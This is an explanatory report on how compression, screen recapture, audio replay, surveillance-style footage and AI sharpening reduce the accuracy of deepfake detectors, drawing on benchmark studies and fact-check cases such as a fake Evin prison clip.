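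WaveRep scored 0.98 on AIGVDBench even though Ma and colleagues had converted all of the benchmark's video to H.264, so one pass of compression need not defeat it. In RPG, however, YouTube had already compressed much of the real footage before Liu and colleagues downloaded it, while the fakes came more directly from the generators. WaveRep's score of 0.93 before the simulated uploads may partly reflect that difference in compression history, and if so, it overstates how well WaveRep recognises traces of generation.

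The sweep has no measurement between zero and five re-encodings, which is where WaveRep's loss occurs. The main results allow a rough estimate for one re-encoding, because 40% of the benchmark's clips had only one. If WaveRep scores 0.52 on fakes with longer chains, it must score about 0.81 on fakes with one re-encoding to reach its overall AUC:

$$0.4 \times 0.81 + 0.6 \times 0.52 \approx 0.64$$

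By the same reasoning, at a 1% false-positive rate WaveRep would catch about a third of the fakes that were re-encoded once and almost none of the others. This estimate is crude because the overall AUC also compares fakes re-encoded fewer times with real clips re-encoded more times. But it suggests that the first re-encoding causes less than a third of the loss in accuracy and the next few cause the rest. The warehouse fire video was re-encoded three times, by WhatsApp, X and TikTok, which puts it in the range where nobody has measured accuracy.

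Compression seems to leave the frame-to-frame changes that D3 measures nearly intact. But RPG's chains drop few frames, if any, so D3's steady results there don't cover services that reduce the frame rate. D3's accuracy also depends heavily on the test set. In *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested D3 on several other benchmarks without added compression. Its average AUC was 0.97 on GenVideo and 0.65 on HRFVideo, a set of highly realistic clips from recent generators such as Seedance.

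The type of fake matters just as much within RPG. Clips from all the generators went through the same kind of chains, so differences between them mostly reflect the generators and the edits. Hunyuan-1.5 is the easiest generator for D3 to detect, yet UFD, RINE and AIGVDet tend to rank its videos as less suspicious than real footage. Skyra-RL does well on LTX-2 but falls below 0.5 on Wan-2.2.

Partial edits are harder for many detectors because much of the real footage remains. When Hi-Light changes only the lighting, WaveRep, VideoFACT and GenD lose much of their advantage. Ivy-xDetector does better on these clips than on any other kind, possibly because it detects light that doesn't fit the scene. The ranking changes again for real clips that SkyReels-V3 has extended. The four detectors with the highest overall AUC all drop sharply, with Ivy-xDetector falling to chance, while GenD improves.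 Liu and colleagues suggest that long extensions accumulate drifting textures, which some weaker detectors can use, and that the generator smooths the signals the stronger ones need.

These scores measure only existing detectors, and the shared files may still contain evidence that those detectors miss. The detectors also fail on different clips, so a combination could do better than any of them alone.

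### Why tests with one re-encoding find small losses

Other recent papers report that compression barely affects their detectors, and Jiang and colleagues make one of the strongest such claims. Like FIRE, their detector relies on reconstruction error, which it computes using the autoencoder of the generator Wan2.1. A classifier then detects patterns in the errors across consecutive frames. They train the autoencoder and the classifier together, so that the autoencoder learns to produce errors that help separate real from fake.

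The real and fake videos in two test sets, FakeParts and HRFVideo, were compressed with H.264 before the trained detector was run on them. FakeParts includes partly edited videos, and HRFVideo is the set of recent, realistic clips on which D3 scored 0.65. Average precision, in the last row, summarises the share of flagged clips that are fake as the threshold is lowered to catch more fakes.

| Test set and measure | No added compression | CRF 18 | CRF 23 | CRF 28 |
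|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeParts, AUC | 0.9735 | 0.9693 | 0.9706 | 0.9695 |
| HRFVideo, AUC | 0.9450 | 0.9405 | 0.9348 | 0.9276 |
| HRFVideo, average precision | 0.8347 | 0.8158 | 0.8023 | 0.7871 |

The loss is negligible on FakeParts. On HRFVideo, the AUC falls by less than 0.02 but average precision falls by almost 0.05, so the extra errors matter more to someone who acts on what the detector flags.

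Umar, Sahar and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Advection Deficit*, report a similarly small loss for a detector based on motion. It turns each frame into a compact grid of numbers with an autoencoder, estimates how everything in the picture has moved, and shifts the grid accordingly to predict the next one. The deficit is the share of the change that the motion fails to explain:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{unexplained}}}{E_{\text{total}}+\epsilon}$$

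$E_{\text{total}}$ is the average squared change between consecutive grids, $E_{\text{unexplained}}$ is the average squared error of the prediction, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the total change is 2.0 and the error is 0.8, the deficit is about 0.4. Shimmering textures and objects that change shape raise the deficit. The full detector combines the deficit with three other measures of motion and change.

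Umar and colleagues re-encoded 385 clips with H.264 at three quality levels. The full detector's AUC fell from 0.8545 at quality 100 to 0.8510 at 75 and 0.8420 at 50. This is weak evidence of robustness, because only 32 of the clips were fake, all from one generator, Stable Video Diffusion. The 95% confidence interval at quality 50, 0.76 to 0.91, is many times wider than the measured loss. Umar and colleagues describe the test as a controlled comparison, not a full simulation of any platform. In a smaller test with 64 clips, reducing the frame rate did much more harm than compression had done.

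The detector was also far from usable before compression. With its threshold set to catch about 90% of the fakes, it flagged 26% of the real clips as fake. On 200 lightly compressed clips from FaceForensics++, its AUC was only 0.56, probably because a face swap leaves the motion of the surrounding scene intact.

RPG differs from these tests more in the number of passes, with codecs and settings that change along the chain, than in the compression strength of each pass. The platform profiles in RPG have CRF values between 10 and 24, while Jiang and colleagues went up to 28, which is stronger compression than any single step in RPG's chains. (The comparison is direct for the four profiles that use H.264.) Training on clips compressed once did not prepare WaveRep for five passes.

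The effect of re-encoding also depends on the kind of evidence a detector uses. Jiang and colleagues take two frames per second and shrink each to at most about 200,000 pixels, compared with about 920,000 in a 720p frame. This shrinking already removes much of the detail that H.264 would remove. Their detector's AUC on HRFVideo even rose slightly, from 0.9450 to 0.9589, after they compressed the individual frames as JPEGs, reduced them and enlarged them again, so it evidently doesn't need the finest detail. A detector like this could lose less accuracy than WaveRep over a long chain of reposts, but Jiang and colleagues did not test such a chain.

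Their test sets may also make the task easier than RPG does. In FakeParts, the fakes and the real videos come from different collections, which can differ in subject, camera work or original resolution. Compressing both identically doesn't remove these differences, so a detector that had learned them would look robust. RPG's fakes are made from the same pool of footage as its real clips, which reduces this risk. Jiang and colleagues tested on collections they had not used in training, so their detector can't simply have memorised the sources, but the two results are not directly comparable.

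One re-encoding can greatly reduce accuracy when the task depends on local detail. *VICA* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects generated videos and marks which parts of a real video an AI tool has edited. The system hides parts of a clip, predicts them from their surroundings and compares the predictions with the actual content. The paper measures the marking with intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the system and the correct answer mark as edited, divided by the area that either marks. A perfect match gives 100%.

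On the original test videos, VICA reached an IoU of 72.7%. After one re-encoding at CRF 23, an ordinary setting within the range of the platform profiles in RPG, this fell to 61.4% with H.264 and 60.9% with HEVC. RelayFormer, a competing system, lost between 28 and 34 percentage points. Finding the edge of an edited patch requires evidence from each small area of the frame, and a system can't make up for a loss in one area by averaging over the rest of the video.

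VICA's ability to tell whole generated videos from real ones seemed much more robust, but this test used a different kind of degradation. It applied JPEG compression, blur and resizing to each frame separately, which leaves out the losses that come from predicting one frame from another. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, VICA's balanced accuracy stayed near 86% at every JPEG quality from 100 down to 60, and it rose to about 91% when the frames were reduced to half size and enlarged again. These results can't show how VICA would do on whole videos after even one H.264 pass.

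### Political deepfakes collected from platforms

RPG uses simulated uploads because they can be controlled. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University instead tested detectors on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection of political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. According to The Hacker News (2025), the deepfakes come from X, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and are the kind of compressed, low-resolution, edited files that tend to defeat detectors tuned on clean samples.

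The Purdue team compared detectors from universities, government and industry. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all the detectors struggled with these deepfakes. Simple file manipulations could also mislead them, especially for video. The comparison matters for newsrooms because it includes commercial products, whereas RPG includes only detectors whose developers have released the code.

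The Purdue test can't show how much of the failure comes from re-encoding. Its collection began in 2018 and spans several generations of forgery tools, so a detector may never have learned the method behind a given clip. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024), which introduced the database, describes a collection of images and videos, mainly from the United States. The collection also includes cheapfakes, which people make with ordinary editing and which may contain no AI traces. Isolating the effect of sharing would require each file as it was before its first upload, which collections gathered from platforms seldom include. The same problem affects the 150 circulating forgeries in GenBuster-200K, another benchmark, which Liu and colleagues considered the closest earlier attempt at realistic conditions.

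## Screen recordings and screens filmed with a phone

The fact-checker looking into the warehouse fire may receive a recording of a screen instead of the posted file. Software on the viewer's device can record the display, or somebody can film the screen with another camera, which is called recapture. A software recording resembles one more re-encoding. Recapture does much more damage, because the second camera films the light coming from the screen.

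### Software screen recordings

When a clip plays, the device decodes it and scales each frame to fit the window. A clip of 1280 × 720 pixels that plays across a phone screen 1080 pixels wide shrinks to about 1080 × 608. The recording software copies the screen at its own frame rate, including any buttons and captions on top of the video, and encodes the result, which quantises the fine detail again.

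Changing the frame rate can also affect detectors that measure motion. If the software records a 24-frame-per-second clip at 30 frames per second, it captures about one frame in four twice. From the values 10, 12, 14, D3 calculates an acceleration of 0. If the middle frame is repeated, the values become 10, 12, 12, 14 and the accelerations are −2 and 2. Smooth motion then looks jerky in both real and fake clips.

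The new file does not retain the original's metadata or any signed provenance record attached to it. Its own metadata describes the recording software and the time of the recording.

### How moiré arises

When a phone films a screen, its lens blurs the picture slightly, and filming at an angle changes the scale from one side of the picture to the other. Reflections add glare. The phone's sensor adds its own noise, and the phone then processes and compresses the picture like any other video.

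The most distinctive mark is moiré, the wavy bands that appear because the screen and the sensor are both grids. Suppose 1,000 columns of screen pixels, with thin dark gaps between them, fall on 960 columns of sensor pixels. The gaps form a pattern with 1,000 cycles across the picture, but the sensor measures it at only 960 points. At sensor column $n$, it records

$$\cos\left(2\pi\cdot 1000\cdot\tfrac{n}{960}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi n+2\pi\cdot 40\cdot\tfrac{n}{960}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi\cdot 40\cdot\tfrac{n}{960}\right)$$

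The term $2\pi n$ drops out because it is a whole number of turns. The recorded pattern therefore has 40 cycles, the difference between 1,000 and 960, and each cycle is 24 sensor pixels wide. If the phone moves slightly closer, so that the same screen columns cover 980 sensor columns, the 40 bands become 20 wider ones. This is why the bands shift and change width when the phone is hand-held. They are often coloured, because screens display and sensors record red, green and blue at separate points.

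A band 24 pixels wide is coarse enough to survive compression and downscaling that would erase a generator's finest patterns. A filmed fake can therefore lose the traces a detector relies on and gain a strong pattern that was absent from its training data.

### What filming does to face-swap detectors

In a pilot study, *Exploring the Impact of Moire Pattern on Deepfake Detectors*, Tariq, Tariq and Woo (2024) used one phone to film 316 face clips, half of them real, playing on one monitor. No detector averaged above 68% on the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged clips that are fake. They compared this with the detectors' usual results in the high 90s, not with results on the same clips before filming.

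*Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) fills that gap with a much larger benchmark. The team took 401 real and 401 fake clips from five collections of face deepfakes, including FaceForensics++. They played each ten-second clip on four screens and filmed it with two phones, with the room lights on and off, which produced 12,832 videos, or 35.64 hours. They ran 15 detectors, as trained by their developers, on the original and filmed clips. The results suggest that the pilot probably exaggerated the loss from filming. The pilot's best detector, ADD, had an AUC of only 0.70 on the benchmark's original clips and about 0.65 on the filmed ones.

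On a scale from 0 to 1, moiré lowered AUC in the benchmark by about 0.10 on average and by 0.254 for the worst combination of detector and phone. The paper's headline figure of 25.4% is this largest loss in percentage points of AUC, though the paper sometimes describes it as a loss of accuracy. The table gives the AUC of six detectors on each screen.

| Detector | Original clips | LG | BenQ | Samsung | Lenovo |
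|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCViT | 0.950 | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| AltFreezing | 0.925 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.829 | 0.837 |
| LipForensics | 0.906 | 0.803 | 0.808 | 0.798 | 0.844 |
| FTCN | 0.902 | 0.659 | 0.653 | 0.689 | 0.706 |
| MAT | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.766 | 0.801 |
| Capsule | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
| Average loss, all 15 detectors | | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.080 |

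The LG and BenQ screens, which have the coarsest pixels, produced the most visible moiré and the largest average drops in detector performance. The lighting hardly mattered. Capsule's performance dropped little, but it was already poor.

Filming a screen also blurs the footage, changes its colours and encodes it again, so moiré may cause only part of these losses. In a separate test, Tariq and colleagues blurred the original clips without filming them. Moderate blur lowered MAT's AUC from 0.870 to 0.713, a drop at least as large as filming caused on any of the screens.

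To isolate the effect of moiré, they also added a synthetic version in software to a subset of the clips. The often-quoted loss of 21.4% comes from this test and applies to only one detector, MAT, whose score fell from 76.8 to 55.4. The scores of the other two detectors rose, from 78.1 to 83.1 for Rossler C23 (a version of the XceptionNet detector from FaceForensics++) and from 73.0 to 86.8 for CADDM. The test shows that synthetic moiré can mislead a detector, but not that it usually does.

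The results for filming combined with compression are harder to believe. The paper concludes that compression makes the damage from filming worse, but under heavy H.264 compression, Rossler C23 was 99.3% accurate on filmed clips and 87.5% on unfilmed ones, and CADDM was 99.0% and 80.1% accurate. Filming shouldn't make a heavily compressed fake easier to detect. An accidental difference between the real and fake clips may have helped the detectors.

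The benchmark is also limited in that nearly all of its filming used a phone on a stand. All of its fakes are altered faces, so it provides little evidence about wholly generated scenes, such as a warehouse fire. People do spread deepfakes by filming screens, though. Tariq and colleagues describe a deepfake of Vladimir Putin declaring martial law, which ran on television and then spread on X as phone footage of the screen. Another filmed fake showed a news presenter reporting an assassination plot against Emmanuel Macron. Filming can be the only easy way to copy a video, because many services block software recording.

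### Why removing moiré made detection worse

Removing the moiré before running the detector made detection worse in tests by Tariq and colleagues. They tried four neural networks built to remove moiré, one of them in two versions, with eleven detectors. The detectors' average AUC was 0.816 on the original clips, 0.730 on the filmed ones, and 0.669 after moiré removal.

The paper's figure of "up to 17.2%" for this damage compares the cleaned clips with the originals, so it includes the loss from filming. The network behind that figure lowered average AUC by 0.086 on top of the loss from filming. The least damaging network lowered it by only another 0.015 and improved some detectors, such as Rossler C23, whose AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.769.

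These networks are trained to turn a photograph of a screen into a clean-looking picture, not to preserve faint traces of a face swap. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the networks erase such traces along with the bands. General-purpose tools did no better on average. Denoising lowered average AUC to about 0.66 and deblurring to about 0.57. Cleaning can help a detector by making the picture more like the detector's training data, but here the further loss of evidence usually outweighed that benefit.

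### Filmed fakes tend to pass as real

AUC doesn't show whether a detector misses more fakes or flags more real clips, and Tariq and colleagues don't report the two errors separately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do so for still images in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. They recaptured 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, scanning a quarter of them from prints and photographing the rest in equal shares from prints, screens and a projection. Of the 17 detectors they tested, 16 caught fewer fakes after recapture, and ten of the 17 flagged fewer real images.

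Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, ran newer detectors on the same collection. The last three rows of the table come from their tests. The other rows come from Li and colleagues, who first trained all their detectors except GPT-4o on part of the collection.

| Detector | Fakes caught, original | Fakes caught, recaptured | Real images flagged, original | Real images flagged, recaptured |
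|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 76.0% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| Fusing | 87.2% | 30.8% | 7.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 69.2% | 7.3% | 23.1% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 29.8% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| DINOv3-Linear | 93.0% | 64.7% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| MetaCLIP2-Linear | 93.9% | 71.9% | 21.6% | 20.9% |

Photographing a fake image on a screen adds a real sensor's noise and a real lens's blur, and removes most of the generator's fine regularities. A detector that relies on those regularities then has no sign of a fake to detect. DIRE, which uses reconstruction error, is the clearest example. It detected nine in ten fakes before recapture and almost none afterwards.

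Detectors that also use picture content keep more of their accuracy. AIDE, which combines pixel statistics with CLIP features, lost only three points, but it flags too many real images to be much use to a newsroom. DINOv3-Linear and MetaCLIP2-Linear, which use features from foundation models, still caught at least about two-thirds of the fakes.

Recapture can also make detectors mistake real images for fakes. Fusing and GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model from OpenAI, flagged about three times as many real images after recapture. Li and colleagues suggest that poor quality and distorted colours mislead such models.

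A fact-checker can find out whether a picture is a recapture. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises photographed screens with 98.9% accuracy from moiré, degraded edges and uneven lighting. These marks don't show whether the content is synthetic, since phone footage of a genuine news broadcast has them too. But they are a good reason to distrust a "real" verdict from a detector that depends on fine pixel traces.

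### The soundtrack

Filming a screen also damages the sound, which passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Müller, Kawa and colleagues measured the effect in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. They played 240 real and 240 synthetic recordings through each combination, 132.5 hours in total. The recordings were in six languages, and the synthetic ones came from four speech generators.

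The main measure was the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. For the best detector, it rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. As with the images, nearly all the new errors were missed fakes. The detector still recognised 97.7% of real recordings, down from 98.3%, but the share of fakes it caught from the generator XTTS v2 fell from 100% to 59.4%.

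When Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files instead of re-recording them, accuracy changed by about three points at most, so background noise doesn't explain the loss. Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones also strengthen some frequencies, weaken others and add echoes. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one synthetic sentence played through two loudspeakers and found that each weakened the frequencies above 4 kHz in a different way. Retraining the detector with echoes measured in Müller and colleagues' own test setups lowered its equal error rate only to 11.0%. The detector would probably do worse with an unfamiliar room and loudspeaker.

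A phone line removes even more of the high frequencies. The standard telephone codec, G.711, keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, according to *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (2026). But phone-quality sound seems to be easier for detectors than re-recorded sound. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind competition in which the winning team's balanced accuracy was 0.87 when the fakes were unprocessed, 0.71 when they had phone quality, and 0.62 when the organisers had played them aloud and re-recorded them. The organisers left the real recordings unchanged, so these figures don't show how often a detector would flag a real phone call as fake.

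Newer detectors may have nearly solved the problem of phone compression, but they may still miss many fakes replayed through a loudspeaker. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the company Neural Defend's tests of its own commercial detector on public collections. The detector was at least 99.7% accurate on speech compressed with several phone and internet-call codecs. On a different collection, it caught 99.8% of fakes in their original form but only 57.6% after loudspeaker replay, while still classifying 99.4% of the replayed real speech as real.

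## Surveillance-style footage: low resolution, noise and low frame rates

Security cameras, video doorbells and police body cameras lose much of a scene's detail while recording, before anyone shares the file. This affects how well detectors work on both real and fake footage, because a forger can edit a surveillance recording or make a generated clip look like one.

### What the camera loses

Suppose a security camera across the road also recorded the warehouse fire. Its image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a scene 20 metres wide, which gives 96 pixels per metre. A face 16 cm wide covers about 15 pixels, and a mouth about 5. With an older camera that records 640 pixels across, the whole face would cover only 5. Face-swap detectors usually enlarge the face to a fixed size, often more than 200 pixels wide, but enlargement can't restore a blending seam that the camera never resolved. VLM-based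 detectors also lose evidence, such as the number of fingers on a hand 9 pixels wide or changes in the letters on a distant sign.

Poor light makes footage noisier. If a pixel collects an average of $N$ particles of light per frame, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one frame to the next. With 10,000 particles the variation is 1% of the signal, and with 100 it is 10%, which people see as grain. Cameras reduce grain by averaging neighbouring pixels or successive frames. Averaging nine pixels cuts random noise to a third, but it also blurs any detail smaller than the group.

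Denoising mainly hurts detectors that rely on pixel traces. In PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), the forensics researcher Hany Farid describes checking a picture's residual noise for patterns specific to digital cameras. A heavily denoised recording may no longer pass that check. Its lack of fine noise also makes it resemble generated video, because a generator's decoder averages away fine noise too.

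Grain that survives can also lead detectors to flag real footage as fake. RPG includes real clips with one of four camera faults: low-light grain, autofocus that keeps readjusting, colour fringes, or the skew in fast-moving objects when a sensor reads the image line by line. Liu and colleagues report that, at the thresholds set by each detector's developers, D3 flagged these clips 39 percentage points more often than ordinary real clips, and VideoFACT and SPLIT about 20 points more often. The figures combine all four faults, so they don't isolate the effect of grain.

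At night, many security cameras light the scene with infrared lamps and record in black and white. VLM-based detectors then can't use colour clues, such as firelight of the wrong shade. Skin, cloth and paint also reflect infrared differently from visible light, so a dark coat can look pale. Foundation-feature detectors may perform poorly on such footage, since CLIP's training data probably included few images like it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

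Compression is often severe because the cameras record around the clock. At one megabit per second, a single camera fills about 11 GB a day. If it records 1080p video at 15 frames per second, each pixel gets about 0.03 bits. The encoder rounds away most fine detail and copies the still background from frame to frame. Detectors based on pixel traces lose the sensor noise that would mark the footage as real, and spatio-temporal detectors have little left to measure outside the moving parts of the scene. Traces of a later edit, however, last until somebody compresses the video again, because the forger adds them after the camera has compressed it.

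### Long gaps between frames

Surveillance systems also save space by recording fewer frames. At 30 frames per second, a person walking past the warehouse moves about 5 cm between frames, or 4 to 5 pixels. At 10 frames per second, the same person moves 14 cm, or 13 pixels.

Spatio-temporal detectors depend on small changes between frames. Umar and colleagues' Latent Advection Deficit is the share of the change between frames that the estimated motion doesn't explain, and it tends to be higher in generated video. Larger jumps make the motion harder to estimate and uncover more background that the previous frame didn't show. Umar and colleagues tested this effect in a pilot with 32 real clips and 32 matching fakes, keeping every frame, every second frame or every third.

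| Frames per second | Average motion between frames | AUC, deficit alone | AUC, full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.8 pixels | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 19.3 pixels | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 28.6 pixels | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Because there are so few clips, the margin of error for the deficit alone is roughly 0.10 at 30 frames per second and 0.14 at 10. The fall from 0.84 to 0.50 is too large to be due to chance, but the small differences between the two columns could be. Much of the loss has already occurred by 15 frames per second, a common rate for security cameras.

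In a separate test, Umar and colleagues dropped every second frame from 50 real videos, and the average deficit rose from 0.43 to 0.62. This suggests that part of the problem comes from real clips, because missing frames make them score more like generated video on this detector.

Scenes with little movement are also difficult. On Umar and colleagues' main collection, the full detector's AUC was 0.89 for clips with a lot of motion and 0.70 for those with very little. They suggest that when almost nothing moves, compression noise and errors in the motion estimate make up more of the measured change. A fixed camera could cause both problems at once, since most of the frame stays still and the few moving objects jump. None of their test collections consists of surveillance footage, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

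The same gaps should disrupt D3, which measures acceleration. Suppose a feature of the picture takes the values 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 in successive frames. The acceleration is always 2. If the camera keeps only every third frame, the values are 0, 9, 36 and the acceleration is 18, nine times as large. A threshold chosen for 30 frames per second would then be wrong for 10. RPG can't show how often this happens, because all its clips run at 24 frames per second.

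### Fakes of CCTV, war, crime and disaster scenes

Tests on actual surveillance footage are scarce. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier benchmarks took their real videos from general web collections or from datasets built for action recognition and object tracking. RPG includes footage from security cameras (CCTV). Many of its fakes start from the first frame of a real video, so a fake based on a CCTV clip begins with that camera's grain and low resolution. But RPG groups CCTV with war, crime, accidents and disasters, so its results don't show how well detectors do on CCTV alone.

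VLM-based detectors miss more fakes in this group than in the rest of the benchmark. At its developers' threshold, Ivy-xDetector's detection rate was 13.7 percentage points lower on these fakes than on the others, and a third as high, which implies rates of about 7% and 21%. Skyra-RL's rate was 12.6 points lower. If these scenes make up about half of the fakes, as they do of the source footage, Skyra-RL caught roughly 21% of the fakes in this group and 34% of the others.

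Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to low picture quality, chaotic motion and plausible stories, all of which match real footage of such events. A warped hand is strong evidence of a fake in a sharp cooking video, but in a dark, shaky clip of a riot it could be motion blur. A collapsing building would be odd in most videos but is expected after an earthquake.

The comparison doesn't separate the three causes, though. That would require running the detectors on sharp and degraded copies of the same fakes. The comparison also covers only fakes, so it can't show whether the detectors are worse at distinguishing real from fake in these scenes or simply label more of the footage "real", whether it is real or fake. If they just label more of it "real", a lower threshold for calling such footage fake could catch some of the missed fakes.

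### Generated clips that imitate security cameras

VnExpress' *5 simple ways to spot a fake AI video* reports a surge in fake "bodycam" and "security camera" clips, whose poor picture quality helps hide the generator's mistakes.

One such clip fooled several large news organisations in June 2025. After Israel struck Evin prison in Tehran, its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared a six-second black-and-white video on X that appeared to show a security camera's view of the gate exploding. According to DW's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025), the outlets that featured or cited it included *The New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD, which later deleted the footage.

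Farid, who co-founded the detection company GetReal, told ABC News Verify that the video's quality was "too poor for proper analysis using forensics or our models", in a report carried by NZCity. The best evidence came from a 2023 photograph of the gate, which showed the same missing tiles and bare shrubs as the video. The strike took place in summer, when the shrubs should have had leaves. The straight lines of a door also wobbled oddly after the gate exploded, and CBS News reported that the sign above the door was wrong. Farid thought somebody had probably used the photograph as the starting image for a video generator. DW points out that turning the picture black and white also makes a reverse image search harder.

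The attack was real, which made the clip easier to believe. This also limits how much a detector could have helped, since a "fake" result would have applied only to the video, not to whether the strike happened.

Copies of the same fake can differ greatly in quality. In late 2025, social media users shared a compilation of four clips that supposedly showed Israeli missiles hitting Iranian bases. Two forensics experts told Full Fact that three of the clips were probably generated and one was probably real. Many of the shared copies were grainy and blurry, but the earliest version Full Fact found, on Instagram, was much sharper, and mistakes were easier to see. A door frame warped, a digital clock showed shifting symbols instead of numbers, and one man didn't react to an explosion.

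A single score for the whole compilation would have been wrong about at least one part. Schenk (2025), in *AI Videos Of Iranian Bases Hit By Israeli Missiles*, also found that one clip came from an Iranian television station and that the account behind the compilation had posted AI-generated imagery before. Both findings came from researching the source, which is possible even when the footage is grainy.

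Detectors do catch some imitations of surveillance footage. Lead Stories' *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026) is about a clip with a false time stamp and the caption "Dock Cam". Two commercial detectors flagged it, with Hive rating it 85.4% likely to be AI-generated and Sightengine 88%. The text on the picture, which included the name of the social media channel, and the AI labels on the posts were easier clues.

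The difference may depend on how the forger produces the surveillance look. If the generator draws the grain and time stamp itself, they pass through its decoder and carry its traces, as the rest of the picture does. If the forger instead shrinks and compresses a finished clip, the traces fade along with the detail. Nobody has published how the shark and Evin clips were made, so this explanation is a guess.

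### AI sharpening

People also try to undo the damage with super-resolution, software that enlarges a picture and adds detail. A neural network trained on sharp pictures and their reduced copies learns which details usually accompany a given blur. It can't determine which details were in a particular scene. The pixel values 103 and 97 average to 100, and so do 110 and 90, so a network that receives only the 100 can only output a plausible pair. If it enlarges a face to eight times its width and height, it produces 64 pixels for every one the camera recorded.

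Super-resolution replaces much of the evidence of a face swap. For *Do Deepfake Detectors Work in Reality?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected fakes from popular online face-swap services, which commonly apply super-resolution as a last step. Leading detectors did little better than random guessing on them. That result alone doesn't prove that super-resolution caused the failures, because the services may also use swapping methods that the detectors had never seen. But Ren and colleagues also tested common processing steps separately and found that they significantly reduced detector performance.

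Coccomini, Caldelli and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Strengths and Weaknesses of Super-Resolution Attack in Deepfake Detection*, found that super-resolution hid the traces of face manipulation but not those of fully synthetic images, possibly because a face swap leaves its traces in a small area, which the software redraws, while a generated picture has them everywhere. Like other kinds of enlargement, super-resolution may also add up-sampling patterns.

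Real footage becomes less reliable when people sharpen it. In September 2025 the FBI released grainy stills of the man it was seeking over the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, and X users asked the chatbot Grok to improve them. PolitiFact reported that Grok turned the US flag design on the man's shirt into a white patch with random shapes and distorted his sunglasses. In response to another request, it made him look like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

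A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the altered pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect", then edited its post to say that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW compared the picture with the FBI's original and found that the altered version showed a watch the man had not been wearing, a meaningless symbol on his cap and a face without wrinkles.

"Real or fake" is a poor question to ask about such a picture, because the man and the moment were real but the software had made up much of the visible detail. The same problem arose with a blurry photograph of suspects arrested near RAF Fairford, an air base in England. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) reports that a sharp version contained a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools. The watermark correctly indicated that AI had processed the picture, but it didn't mean the arrests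 were invented.

A generator can also replace the poor recording altogether. In November 2026, a video on TikTok and X seemed to show a clear view of a woman falling from a gym window. Lead Stories' *FAKE 2026 Video Based On 2024 Indonesian Incident* (2026) traced it to genuine but blurry, partly blocked CCTV footage of a fatal accident in Pontianak, Indonesia. The new version showed the whole fall in detail that no camera had recorded. Hive, Sightengine and a check for SynthID all found no sign of AI. Lead Stories identified the fake by comparing it with the original footage.

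## How one threshold lets fakes through and flags real footage

Developers usually choose a detector's threshold once, on clean files. Compression, downscaling and camera faults then change the scores, but the threshold stays the same. The detector may then label nearly everything real or nearly everything fake, depending on which way the scores move.

### Shifted scores and merged scores

Suppose a detector's scores for real clips form a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for fakes form a curve of the same shape centered on 3. The developers set the threshold halfway between them, at 1.5. The table shows what three kinds of degradation would do (the numbers are invented).

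| | Mean score, real | Mean score, fake | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files | 0 | 3 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 2 | −2 | 1 | 31% | 0.02% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 2 | 2 | 5 | 99.98% | 69% | 0.98 |
| Only the fakes' scores fall | 0 | 0.5 | 16% | 7% | 0.64 |

When all the scores move by 2, the detector still ranks clips as well as before, and moving the threshold by 2 in the same direction restores the original error rates. When the fakes' scores fall among those of the real clips, even the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of only 60%.

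Sharing tends to bring the scores of real and fake footage closer together because it removes the differences that detectors measure. According to *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026), this helps explain why the spectra of real and generated video are much closer together than those of real and generated images.

In RPG, FIRE flags every clip at its default setting, while RINE flags 0.4% of the fakes and 0.1% of the real clips. Neither detector ranks the clips much better than chance (the AUC is 0.545 for FIRE and 0.491 for RINE), so a new threshold would only trade missed fakes for false alarms. WaveRep wouldn't gain much from a new threshold either, since it catches only slightly more fakes at a 1% false-positive rate than at its own threshold.

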